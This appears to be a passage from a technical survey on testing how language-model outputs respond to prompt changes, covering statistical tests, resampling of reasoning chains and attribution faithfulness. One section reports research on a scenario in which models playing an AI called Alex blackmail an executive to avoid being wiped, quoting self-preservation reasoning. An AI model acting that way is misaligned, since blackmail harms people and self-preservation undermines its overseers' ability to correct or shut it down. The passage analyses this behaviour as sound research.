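Averaging p-values over synonyms doesn't give a valid p-value. Suppose three synonyms have p-values of 0.001, 0.6 and 0.7. The average is 0.43, which isn't significant, although one substitution almost certainly had an effect. If the three tests were independent and none of the substitutions mattered, the average would fall below 0.05 only about 0.06% of the time, rather than 5%, so the method would miss many real effects.

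Averaging p-values can also produce too many false alarms. Suppose two p-values are equal when the first is above 0.1 and add up to 0.1 otherwise. Each is valid by itself, but their average is at or below 0.05 in 10% of cases. Doubling the average guarantees validity but makes real effects harder to detect. To test whether any of three synonyms had an effect, an analyst can instead multiply the smallest p-value by three, which gives 0.003 in the example above.

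That multiplication is a form of the Bonferroni correction, which Rauba and colleagues recommend for DBPA. The correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. If no word in a 100-word prompt matters, testing each word at the 5% level would produce five false alarms on average. The correction lowers the threshold to 0.05/100 = 0.0005. In the study of roles, only two of the 18 significant results had p-values below 0.001, so at most those two could pass the corrected threshold for all 72 tests.

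The number of shuffles limits how small a p-value can be. With B shuffles and the formula above, the minimum is 1/(B + 1), so reaching 0.0005 takes at least 1,999 shuffles. With DBSA's 500 shuffles, the p-value can't go below about 0.002, which is small enough for testing at most 25 words. DBSA's code omits the two added ones in the formula, so it can report a p-value of exactly zero, but that doesn't make the evidence stronger. Extra shuffles take little computation because they reuse the existing answers and distances.

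Generating the answers is the expensive part. With 100 words, three synonyms for each and 40 answers in each sample, the DBSA algorithm as written needs

$$100 \times 3 \times (40 + 40) = 24{,}000$$

answers, because it draws a new original sample for every synonym. Drawing the original sample once and reusing it reduces the total to 12,040. The drawback is that an unusual original sample then affects every word's score, although the Bonferroni correction remains valid when tests depend on each other.

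A stricter threshold also requires larger samples. By the usual approximation, keeping 80% power with 100 tests takes about 2.4 times as many answers per sample as a single test, or about 95 instead of 40. The algorithm as written would then need about 57,000 answers. Embedding the answers costs little by comparison. At the January 2025 price that Rauba and colleagues quote for OpenAI's ada-002, embedding 24,000 answers of 256 tokens each would cost about 60 cents.

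An auditor who already suspects a few parts of a prompt needs far fewer answers. Testing only the name in a legal prompt, against one alternative, requires 80 answers and no correction for multiple comparisons.

### What counts as similar

DBPA assumes that if people judge two pairs of answers to be equally similar, their embeddings will be equally far apart. Real embedding models only approximate this, and their embeddings also vary with tone and style. Strictly, then, a rejection implies only a shift in the similarity scores, although Rauba and colleagues write that it implies a detectable shift in meaning. The instruction "Act as a comedian" could lead to a rejection just by adding jokes, with the medical advice unchanged. Rauba and colleagues warn that failing to reject doesn't show that the distributions are the same. They also call the paper conceptual, and want stronger evidence, tests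 in other domains and clearer guidance on choosing embeddings and distances. For DBSA, they add that reliable neighbours are hard to find and can vary in their distance from the original word.

Other tests replace embeddings with measures suited to their purpose. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) gives customers a way to check whether an API serves the model they pay for. The company might have compressed the model, fine-tuned it or added a watermark. The customer samples answers from the API and from a trusted copy of the model, then compares the two samples using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). This distance depends on a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of two texts. MMD is closely related to energy distance.

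A kernel that equals 1 for identical texts and 0 otherwise can in principle detect any difference between two distributions. But when answers are long and samples are small, hardly any two texts will be identical, so the test has little evidence for telling the distributions apart. The paper therefore uses a kernel based on the Hamming distance, which counts the positions where two texts differ. This kernel can't detect every possible difference, but according to the paper it works well for the kinds of tampering studied there.

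By this measure, "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy" differ in all five positions, although they give the same advice. This would be a serious fault in a test of whether medical advice has changed, but not in a customer's check for a substituted model, where any systematic difference in wording is evidence.

Exact matching works better when there are few possible outputs. *AgentProv* (2026) checks companies that provide models for AI agents by looking at which tools a model chooses. Its statistic is the squared distance between two sets of choice frequencies. In the 50/50 example, the frequencies are (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0), so the squared distance is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, the same as the energy distance.

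Prompt Detective, which *Don't Change My View* (2025) applies to auditing ideological bias, tests whether two system prompts are the same. It runs the model on the same questions under both prompts, embeds the answers, and computes the cosine similarity of the two average embeddings. The permutation test shuffles answers only within each question, so differences between topics can't be mistaken for an effect of the system prompt. But like DBSA with cosine distance, it compares only averages. It also ignores the average embedding's length, which reflects how much the answers vary. If a new system prompt made the answers more uniform without changing the direction of their average, Prompt Detective would not detect the change.

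### Real differences that don't matter

A test with enough data will detect even tiny differences, and this is a problem if almost any edit changes the output distribution a little. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct whether the statistician "RA Fisher" was great, and then asked about "R.A. Fisher". The probability of "Yes" was about 0.87 for the first version and 0.95 for the second. They drew 168,700 answers to each, but by the formula given earlier, about 210 would usually reveal a gap of this size. (One description of the experiment also changes the ending of the question to "a great man", so the full stops may not account for the whole gap.)

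The rejection is statistically correct, but few users would care about it. Acharyya and colleagues therefore change the hypothesis. The user supplies a set of rewordings that should count as equivalent, and the test checks whether the model's outputs for the changed prompt differ from its outputs for every rewording. The test statistic is the gap between the changed prompt's rate of "Yes" and the nearest rate among the rewordings. If the rewordings have rates of 0.84, 0.87, 0.90 and 0.95, a changed prompt with a rate of 0.93 is only 0.02 from the nearest and would probably pass. A changed prompt with a rate of 0.60 is 0.24 away and would fail.

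The general idea works with any distance between distributions, including energy distance, but Acharyya and colleagues develop the theory for yes-or-no answers. Adding rewordings reduces the test's power, because each one is another chance for a noisy estimate to fall near the changed prompt's rate. The user decides which differences count as harmless by choosing the rewordings, so a set that is too broad could hide a real bias.

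Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, make a similar objection to audits that change a single attribute. On 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time when they swapped the patient's gender and 14.1% of the time when they paraphrased one sentence instead. The difference was not statistically significant. Changing "he" to "she" alters the wording as well as the gender, and a significant DBPA result can't show which of these changed the model's output.

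Their remedy is to compare each targeted edit with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the tokens. For each prompt, they subtract the shift caused by the paraphrase from the shift caused by the edit, then test whether the average difference is above zero. They applied this to MedPerturb, a medical benchmark whose creators had reported that models were sensitive to gender and writing style. Only 5 of 120 tests were significant, when about 6 would be expected by chance. The method doesn't rule out every effect, since they also used it on a task of guessing people's occupations from short biographies and found a clear gender bias.

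Even if swapping the gender changes answers as often as paraphrasing does, gender may still matter. Paraphrasing might change answers in both directions equally often, while swapping the gender always changes them in the same direction. Yang and colleagues therefore also use a regression that measures direction, which suits questions with a fixed list of answers. Energy distance can't show direction because it is never negative. For open-ended advice, the auditor would have to score each answer on something specific, such as whether it calls the person liable.

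An analyst using DBPA could apply the same kind of control by comparing the effect of "Act as a doctor" with that of an irrelevant sentence of the same length. This would show whether the role has more effect than any extra sentence does. Yang and colleagues use a fixed, irrelevant sentence as one of their baselines.

Auditors often want to conclude that a change makes no practical difference. An ordinary test for a difference can't support that conclusion, because a p-value of 0.67 may only mean that the sample was too small. An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the distributions differ by at least a stated margin, and rejecting that assumption is evidence that the difference is smaller. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) studies such tests for distances like the MMD. The auditor has to state the largest acceptable difference in advance, which is difficult when the unit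 is a distance between embeddings. It is easier when the quantity has a plain meaning, such as a difference of two percentage points in how often the model recommends surgery.

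## Resampling reasoning steps and reusing random draws

Random variation is harder to deal with in reasoning models. Such a model writes a long text, known as a chain of thought, before it gives its answer, and this text also varies from run to run. A changed prompt can therefore affect which chains the model is likely to write, as well as which answer follows a given chain:

$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_c p(c \mid x)\; p(a \mid x, c)$$

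Suppose a model recommends radiation 90% of the time when its reasoning chain begins with the tumour's position, and 30% of the time when the chain begins with the patient's age. If the original prompt produces both kinds of chain equally often, the model recommends radiation 60% of the time overall. If a changed prompt produces the first kind two-thirds of the time and leaves the 90% and 30% rates unchanged, the overall rate rises to 70%. An analyst who holds one original chain fixed and re-scores only the final answer would find no effect.

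Resampling lets the chain change. The analyst cuts a chain at some point, keeps the text before the cut, and has the model continue from there many times. (CAGE, by contrast, follows influence through one fixed text.)

### Forking tokens

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) used resampling to look for forking tokens, single tokens where substituting another likely token leads to a very different outcome. They had GPT-3.5 answer questions step by step, taking the most likely token each time. Then, at every position, they tried each alternative token with a probability of at least 5% and drew 30 continuations from each.

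In one question, the model had to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the 34th token, where the model wrote "Mia". After that, nearly every continuation ended with Mia Sara, who was born on the same day in 1967. No answer had a probability much above 40% at the start, but the model's confidence in this wrong answer was close to 100% by the end. Other forks were less obvious. In one arithmetic problem, the likely answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening parenthesis or the word "by".

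A statistical test found at least one abrupt change in 63% of the answers to a letter puzzle, 43% of those to general-knowledge questions and none of those to a coin-flip puzzle. Each task had only 30 questions, because analysing one answer took about a million tokens.

Estimates from 30 continuations are also noisy. If half of the continuations end in a given answer, the standard error of that share is 9 percentage points, so the curve will jump about by chance from one token to the next. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) used two models with 8 billion parameters and drew 1,000 continuations at every token for two questions, and 200 per token or sentence for 100 questions. Most of the jumps disappeared, but a few sharp forks remained. The remaining noise shrank with the square root of the sample size, as sampling theory predicts. Most tokens therefore matter less than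 they appear to in a plot based on 30 continuations.

*Forking Fast* also saves computation by averaging neighbouring positions between the detected forks. With 30 continuations at every fourth token, this was about as accurate as using 100. But it was slightly less accurate than the raw data at the largest forks, which are presumably the ones an analyst most wants to measure.

### Removing one sentence

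In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) worked with sentences because a single token is rarely a step of reasoning. They chose ten mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect reasoning chain for each. The chains averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence, they compared 100 continuations that started just before it with 100 that started just after it.

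A model that continues from just before a sentence often writes nearly the same sentence again. Bogdan and colleagues therefore kept only the continuations that began with a sentence T whose embedding was not close to that of the original sentence S. The importance of S is

$$\text{importance}(S) = D\big(p(a \mid T \text{ in place of } S)\,\big\|\,p(a \mid S \text{ kept})\big)$$

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of final answers. If the model is right 80% of the time with S and 50% of the time without it, the importance is 0.22.

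Earlier researchers had interrupted the chain and forced the model to answer immediately. When Bogdan and colleagues tried this, sentences that carry out calculations changed the answer most. When they resampled instead, the most important sentences were those that set out a plan or expressed doubt about an earlier step, which they call thought anchors.

The two methods disagree because a calculation may follow almost inevitably from an earlier plan. One of the problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first pursued the answer 20, counting four bits for each of the five digits, but the leading 6 needs only three bits, so the answer is 19. Suppose the model decides to check by converting the number to binary, and then does so. If forced to answer, it would probably be wrong before the conversion and correct afterward, so the conversion gets a high score.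 If the analyst instead resamples from just before the conversion, the model will nearly always carry it out anyway, so the decision to check gets the credit. The conversion is still necessary, but it scores low because removing it alone changes nothing, as with "walnuts" in the nut prompt.

These results come from ten problems on which the model's answers varied. Resampling every sentence of an average chain 100 times would take about 30 million tokens, so larger studies need a lot of compute.

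### When a removed idea comes back

After a sentence is replaced, the model may still express the same idea a few sentences later. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) measures how persistent an idea is. The method regenerates the chain from the removed sentence and searches the new text for the sentence closest to it in meaning. If the match is close enough, the method cuts the chain at the match and regenerates again. The resilience of the original sentence is the number of rounds before the idea stops reappearing. A second importance score compares the original outcomes with those of chains in which the idea never reappears.

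Macar and colleagues applied resampling to a scenario devised by Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic. The model plays Alex, an AI system that reads a company's emails. It learns that an executive named Kyle will wipe it at 5 pm, and that Kyle is having an affair. For each of four open reasoning models, they took 20 reasoning chains that ended in blackmail and drew 100 continuations for every sentence. Another model sorted the outcomes into six categories, from acceptance to explicit blackmail.

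Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had the lowest resilience in all four models and usually disappeared after one to four rounds. Their importance was also very low, at about 0.001 to 0.003. If blackmail were about 50% likely, that would be a shift of 2 to 4 percentage points in its probability. Sentences containing plans for blackmail had more influence.

The figures may be low partly because the outcome was already nearly settled, so that hardly any sentence could have much effect. If outcomes were evenly split, two samples of 100 would differ by about 0.01 on average through chance alone, which is more than the reported importance. The outcome was therefore probably close to certain at many of these points, as it might well be in chains selected for ending in blackmail.

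The result is also limited to the effect of the sentences and doesn't rule out an effect of the motive they express. Removing "My primary goal is survival" leaves the emails about the 5 pm wipe in the prompt, where they can still influence every later step. An analyst would have to change the emails to find out whether the threat of being wiped matters. Macar and colleagues call their result a null finding and don't claim that it settles whether these models act to preserve themselves.

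Discarding every chain in which the idea returns is simpler than cutting and regenerating, but it can make an idea look important when it has no effect. Suppose half of all chains end in blackmail, and survival comes up again in 60% of those and 20% of the others without influencing the outcome. Discarding the chains that mention it would lower the blackmail rate from 50% to 33%. Regenerating from the point where the idea returns largely avoids this error, because it keeps everything the model wrote before that point.

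The high importance of planning sentences is less surprising, because a chain that never contains a plan to threaten Kyle is unlikely to end in a threat. Their score therefore partly measures how close they are to the threat.

### Sentences written by hand and by the model

Researchers have often tested reasoning by inserting sentences they wrote into a model's chain of thought. Macar and colleagues compared this with a method they call on-policy, in which the model generates many possible next sentences and software selects those with the desired meaning, such as doubt or an ethical concern. They also tried inserting sentences from other models and from the same model's other chains.

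In the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing, the handwritten and borrowed sentences mostly had effects near zero on the final decision. The model's own resampled sentences had larger effects, and in some cases reduced blackmail or whistleblowing by 100%. The difference was smaller in the text immediately after the insertion. In the blackmail cases, handwritten sentences changed the plan there 65% of the time and resampled ones 67%, while 25% of the handwritten sentences and 11% of the resampled ones had no local effect. On mathematics problems, by contrast, 9% of the handwritten sentences had no local effect, compared with 32% of the resampled ones.

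A sentence in a given place would have the same effect whether a person or the model had written it, because the model has no separate record of who wrote it. But resampling and handwriting supply different sentences. After speculating that Kyle's mistress might have his passcode, one model produced "However, that's speculative" and moved on to another plan. A handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could go almost anywhere, and in one chain the model continued as if it weren't there.

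This limits what a handwritten edit can show about causes. A general remark about ethics may fail to reduce blackmail even if an ethical objection of the kind the model does write at that point would change its decision. Handwritten edits are the right test of whether someone can steer a model by editing its chain. To study how the model's usual reasoning leads to its answers, researchers should insert text that the model would plausibly write there.

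### Following a changed prompt through the chain

*Thought Branches* also examines how a hint in the prompt affects reasoning. The hint was a sentence such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", added to a multiple-choice question for which B was wrong. Macar and colleagues found 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of hinted answers by at least 10 percentage points. For each, they picked a chain that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt and drew 100 continuations from the first sentence of the chain, 100 from the first two sentences, and so on.

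The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as they supplied more of the chain. They conclude that the hint slightly influences many small decisions throughout the chain. For example, the word "Wait", which often introduces a correction, appeared 30% less often in hinted chains.

The rising share is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Any chain that ends in B should make B more likely as the model receives more of it, with or without a hint. A fairer test would compare these chains with chains that reached B without a hint.

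Another experiment had a small model, Qwen3-8B, decide whether to interview job applicants whose résumés differed only in the name. On average over eight résumés, a statistical model attributed 77.5% of the gap in interview decisions between Black women and White men to differences in the kinds of sentences in the chains of thought. This mediation was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés. An audit that held the chain of thought fixed would miss that part of the bias.

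### Keeping the random draws fixed

Resampling deals with randomness by drawing many times. Another approach uses the same random numbers for both prompts, so that luck affects both answers alike. With two possible answers, the software can draw a number between 0 and 1 and choose A if it is below A's probability. If a changed prompt raises that probability from 60% to 70%, the results are:

| Shared random number | Original prompt | Changed prompt |
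|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | A | A |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | B | A |
| Above 0.7 | B | B |

When the two prompts share random numbers, the answer changes 10% of the time, always from B to A, compared with 46% for independent draws. Sharing the numbers affects only how the answers pair up, so each prompt still gives A at its own rate.

With a whole vocabulary, the usual method is the Gumbel-max rule. The software draws a random number u_v for every token v from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution and chooses

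$$\text{token} = \arg\max_v \big[\log p(v) + u_v\big]$$

This rule picks each token v with probability exactly p(v). Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, store the state of the random number generator at each step and reuse it after changing the text. The rule satisfies counterfactual stability, which means that if it originally picked A, it can switch to B only if the change multiplies B's probability by a larger factor than A's.

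Sharing the draws reduces the number of answers needed to measure the shift. If each answer scores 1 for A and 0 for B, the shift is the average difference between the changed prompt's score and the original's. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) shows that the variance of this difference is larger with independent draws than with shared ones, by twice the covariance of the two scores under shared draws. Here that covariance is 0.60 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.18, so the variance is 0.09 with shared draws and 0.09 + 0.36 = 0.45 with independent ones. Because the variance is five times smaller with shared draws, the earlier requirement of about 353 answers per prompt falls to about 71.

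In this simple case, a single difference proves that the probabilities have changed, because identical probabilities and draws always give identical answers. Twenty-nine pairs give a 95% chance of at least one difference. But an analyst who can control the random draws can usually read the two probabilities directly, so the practical benefit has to come from longer answers.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues measured the benefit of shared random draws for comparing different models on the same questions, not different prompts for one model. With shared draws, comparing two Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters needed 40% fewer samples, and comparing very similar models needed up to 75% fewer. Very different models showed almost no benefit. Comparing two slightly different prompts should resemble comparing similar models, at least until the two answers diverge.

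Chatzi and colleagues show such a divergence in a story that Llama 3 8B wrote about a Captain Lyra, whose name they changed to Maeve after the first sentence. With fresh draws, the new story diverged from the original within a few words. With the original draws, it followed the original for about two sentences before diverging, and the ending changed from sad to happy. Once one text is a word longer than the other, the random numbers no longer line up with the same points in the story. In a chain of 4,000 tokens, much of the saving from reusing draws would probably be lost.

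The method also needs control over sampling, which an API that returns only text doesn't provide. To restart partway through an answer, the analyst must restore the random number generator to the state it had at that position, so reusing the seed, the number that starts the generator, isn't enough.

### "What would it have said?"

An auditor may want to know what a model would have told Maria, given that it told John he was liable. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this from asking what the model tends to tell Maria. Resampling can answer the second question, but the first has no definite answer until someone specifies how random numbers are turned into tokens. This is because two samplers can produce the same probabilities for every prompt and still differ in what they would have told Maria.

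Suppose the original prompt gives radiation, surgery and drugs probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and a changed prompt gives 30%, 30% and 40%. The model originally said "surgery". The chance that it would have said "surgery" under the changed prompt depends on the sampler:

| How the draws are linked | Chance of "surgery" again |
|---|---|
| Independent draws | 30% |
| One shared number, options listed as radiation, surgery, drugs | 33% |
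| Shared Gumbel numbers | 83% |
| One shared number, options listed as surgery, radiation, drugs | 100% |

With one shared random number, each option gets an interval as long as its probability, so the order of the options determines which intervals overlap. The model and the patient are the same in every row.

Gumbel-max is the most common choice, but *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that it always makes the observed token more likely in the counterfactual. Here it raises the probability of "surgery" from 30% to 83%. Chatzi and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of stability must be justified for each application. If nobody recorded the random numbers, Ravfogel and colleagues draw new ones that could have produced the observed text, but this still requires assuming a particular sampler.

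Sharing random draws between runs doesn't affect averages, but it does affect any figure based on pairs of answers. When Corvelo Benz and colleagues had GPT-4o judge pairs of answers, Llama 3.1 8B and a compressed version of it tied for first place with independent draws, but the original ranked ahead when the draws were shared. An auditor can therefore report that a changed name raised the rate of "liable" from 60% to 70% without mentioning the sampler. But the claim that the name changed one answer in ten is true only if the draws were shared in a particular way.

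## Testing whether sensitivity scores explain behaviour

Every sensitivity measure produces scores, but the scores may not reveal anything true about the model. Researchers test them by treating them as predictions. If "black" has the highest score in the translation prompt and "dog" the lowest, changing "black" should affect the output more than changing "dog". The researchers make such changes and check whether the effects match the scores. The result depends heavily on the kind of change they choose.

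### Deleting, keeping and nudging the top words

A deletion curve shows how the target score falls as the analyst deletes tokens one at a time, starting with the one that has the highest sensitivity score. Suppose a logit starts at 5 and falls to 2, 1 and 0 as the analyst deletes three tokens, so the curve's average height is 2. If another ranking of the same tokens gives 5, 4, 2 and 0, the average is 2.75. The lower average shows that the first ranking places the influential tokens earlier. For an insertion curve, the analyst starts with every token removed and restores those with the highest sensitivity scores first, so a good ranking makes the curve rise quickly.

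Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which DeYoung and colleagues codified in 2020, test a set of words instead of an order. Let R be the set of highest-scoring words and s the score of the original answer:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x \text{ without } R)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(R \text{ alone})$$

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Comprehensiveness is measured on the original answer, even if the model would now give a different one, as *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out. The analyst chooses the size of R. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) repeats both tests with the top 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the tokens.

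The two tests can give opposite results for the same word. In the idealised nut prompt, where either "walnuts" or "cashews" is enough for the answer "No", choosing "walnuts" alone gives a sufficiency of 0, the best possible score, and a comprehensiveness of 0, the worst possible. In the translation prompt, choosing "French" alone gives 1 on both, so it passes comprehensiveness and fails sufficiency. In each prompt, only a set with both words passes both tests.

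The names of the two tests are easy to mix up. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) swaps the descriptions of the tests in its text, although its formulas are correct. Rezaee and colleagues define comprehensiveness as the score that remains after removal, so a low value is good in their tables.

Another test leaves every word in place. Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*, look for the smallest change to the embeddings of the words in R that alters the model's prediction y:

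$$\varepsilon_R = \min \lVert \delta \rVert \quad \text{such that} \quad f(e(x) + \delta) \neq y$$

Here e(x) is the list of embeddings, f gives the model's prediction, and δ may be nonzero only for the words in R. If the prediction depends on those words, a small change to their embeddings should be enough to change it, so a lower value is better. Nobody can compute the minimum exactly for a large network, so Yin and colleagues approximate it with PGD, an attack that takes many small steps guided by the gradient.

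They applied these tests to eight scoring methods, using the language model BERT to classify film reviews as positive or negative. These are five of the methods, with a random order for comparison:

| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Smallest change (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.562 | 0.626 |
| Occlusion | 0.498 | 0.655 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.420 | 0.711 |
| VaPGD | 0.373 | 0.542 |
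| Gradient norm | 0.371 | 0.546 |
| Random order | 0.202 | 0.853 |

Integrated gradients does better than the gradient norm on comprehensiveness but clearly worse on the smallest change. LIME and occlusion do best when the test removes words, as expected, since both compute their scores by removing words. If a test deletes a single word the same way occlusion does, no method can beat occlusion, because it ranks words by the same number the test measures. Its advantage is less certain when the test removes several words, because removing one word at a time misses redundant words such as "walnuts" and "cashews".

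Yin and colleagues' VaPGD has a similar advantage on the smallest-change test, because both use PGD. VaPGD runs a PGD attack on the whole sentence and scores each word by how far its embedding moves. But the plain gradient norm did almost as well without PGD, so the shared attack can't explain much of the result. Both methods and the test measure local sensitivity.

*Don't Go Breaking My LLM* uses LIME and Kernel SHAP partly because such methods tend to do well on removal tests. A good result from a method chosen for this reason is weak evidence that its scores are faithful in any other sense.

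The tests also differ over words that count against the prediction. Yin and colleagues give the example of a sentence that the model rates as positive even though it contains "hate". Removing "hate" hardly lowers the positive rating, so a method gets no credit on comprehensiveness for finding it. Shifting the word's embedding towards something even more negative might reverse the rating, so the method does get credit on the smallest-change test. Whether "hate" is important depends on whether the user has in mind removing the word or shifting its embedding.

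Removing words disturbs the rest of the model's output more than making small changes to their embeddings. Yin and colleagues tested this on a parser, a model that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence. The similarity between its output before and after the change was about 0.8 for removal and 0.95 for small embedding changes. However, the altered embeddings generally don't correspond to real words.

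The ranking of methods can depend on how researchers compare the outputs, even when they remove the same words. In Rezaee and colleagues' biography experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, LIME outscored string matching (0.131 to 0.060) when the researchers tested whether new answers implied the original sentence, but scored lower (0.421 to 0.725) when they measured the log-likelihood of that sentence. They also call it circular to use log-likelihood to evaluate methods that compute their scores from it.

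To remove some of this arbitrariness, Nguyen proposes that a test should change only the tokens that could receive importance and measure the same quantity that the method explained. If the importance scores describe the log-probability of an existing answer, the analyst should re-score that answer rather than generate a new one. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* adds that deletion results are comparable only if all methods are tested with the same kind of deletion.

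### How much an axiom proves

Nguyen followed this rule in a test of integrated gradients on the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE-1B-7B. For each token of the model's answers, Nguyen deleted or restored up to 12 positions in order of their scores, then compared the area under the curve with the areas for five random orders. The scores beat random order for 91% of answer tokens when Nguyen deleted positions and 78% when Nguyen restored them.

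Scores with a larger completeness residual, the amount by which they miss their required total, tended to do slightly worse. The residual's rank correlation with the margin over random order was −0.26 under deletion and −0.22 under insertion. Squaring these correlations suggests that the residual accounts for about 7% and 5% of the variation in the ranks.

The weak relation makes sense because completeness concerns the total of the scores, while deletion and insertion tests depend on their order. Suppose the correct scores for three words are 3, 1 and 0. Doubling them to 6, 2 and 0 makes the total wrong by 100% but keeps the order. Changing them to 0, 1 and 3 keeps the total correct but reverses the order. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that some evaluations use completeness itself as a measure of faithfulness, which every method with that property passes automatically.

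Satisfying an axiom is evidence about what the scores mean, such as whether they divide up a total, but it is poor evidence about whether the highest-scoring words are the ones that most affect the model's output. The deletion results are limited evidence too. Nguyen tested no other scoring method, and a method might beat a random order just by ranking content words above punctuation.

### The impossibility theorem

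Bilodeau and colleagues prove that certain axioms guarantee nothing for some questions about behaviour. Their theorem concerns a user who sees a feature's score and uses it to decide between two hypotheses about the model, for instance that raising the feature slightly would raise the output or that it would lower it. The user's decision rule has two success rates. Specificity is how often the rule is right when one hypothesis, the null, is true, and sensitivity is how often it is right when the other, the alternative, is true. Each rate is the worst case over all models that fit the corresponding hypothesis.

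Someone who ignores the model and tosses a coin gets 50% on both. Someone who always picks the same hypothesis gets 100% on one and 0% on the other. The theorem states that no rule based only on the scores can do better than this trade-off:

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

The scoring method must be complete and linear, as SHAP and integrated gradients are. Linear means that if the model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. The baseline must include values outside the small range the user is asking about. The possible models must be flexible enough, as ordinary neural networks are, to behave in either of the two ways within that range and to be piecewise linear outside it.

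A small example shows why the scores fail. Take a feature with an actual value of 1 and a baseline of 0, and suppose the user wants to know what happens between 0.8 and 1.2. Here are two models, with straight lines between the values shown:

| Feature value | Rising model | Falling model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 1 (actual value) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

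Any complete method must give the feature a score of 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 in both models. The score is positive in both, but raising the feature raises one model's output and lowers the other's. If the models also have other features that they ignore, linearity ensures that the score is still 0.5. Bilodeau and colleagues prove more generally that, for any behaviour near the feature's actual value and any score, some model has both. This is possible because the model's output can vary between that neighbourhood and the baseline in whatever way produces the required score.

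The gradient distinguishes the two models because it is +1 in one and −1 in the other. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always correctly indicates whether the output is sensitive to a feature, provided the changes are small enough. It fails for larger changes.

To see how often the problem arises outside the worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues also studied random curves of the form axⁿ − x, which are too simple for the main theorem to cover. With a suitable baseline, the sign of any complete and linear score disagreed with the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained neural networks on eight datasets of tables and images. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing, both at finding whether to raise or lower a feature and at identifying features with no effect. Gradients and LIME could do better on the simple tabular data, but no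 method clearly beat guessing on images.

The proof assumes continuous inputs, such as embeddings, though Bilodeau and colleagues say that it extends to features with more than a few possible values. A word in a prompt has thousands of possible values, so a score that compares "senior" with a blank, for example, guarantees nothing about the effect of using "junior" instead. The theorem does not apply if the only options are to keep the word or delete it and deletion is the baseline, because no other values remain.

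Nguyen correctly observes that the theorem showing integrated gradients to be unreliable doesn't apply to the mixture-of-experts model, because the theorem assumes completeness, which fails there. But this is no reason for more confidence in integrated gradients, since the failure of that assumption doesn't make the method reliable.

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest a simple remedy: define the question first, then query the model directly. To find the correct answers in their experiments, they made 20 copies of each example that differed in only one feature and ran the model on all of them. Similarly, a user who wants to know whether a junior official would get a different answer from a senior one can send both prompts. With access to probabilities, two runs give an exact answer for this prompt.

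The remedy requires the user to already have a question, but people often turn to a heat map because they don't know which word to ask about. Each new question also needs new runs, and the results cover only the inputs tried.

### Agreement between methods

If two methods highlight different words, a user may conclude that at least one of them is wrong. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) found that popular methods often differed on which features were most important, and that practitioners tended to choose between them by rules of thumb.

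Methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they often measure different things. In the biography experiment of Rezaee and colleagues, LIME's top sentence was among the two highest-scoring sentences under single removals 76% of the time, counting ties, compared with 25% for gradient times input's top sentence. LIME and single removals both measure how much the answer's probability falls when sentences are missing, so they should agree more often.

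Madsen and colleagues cite research showing that two models with practically the same accuracy can produce contradictory scores for the same input. Both sets of scores may be right, because equally accurate models can rely on different words.

Agreement does not prove correctness either. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input on features inside the small language model GPT-2. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites the model's internal values at one layer as a combination of 32,768 features, most of them zero for any given text. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from these features whether a film review was positive. They then used the three methods to score each feature's importance to the probe.

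Xie and Al-Moubayed measured actual effects by raising each of 116 features inside GPT-2 and recording the change in the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful". For a probe with one hidden layer, the three sets of sensitivity scores had rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with each other, but their correlations with the size of the measured effects were only 0.20 to 0.28. Their correlations with the direction of the effects were slightly negative and not statistically significant.

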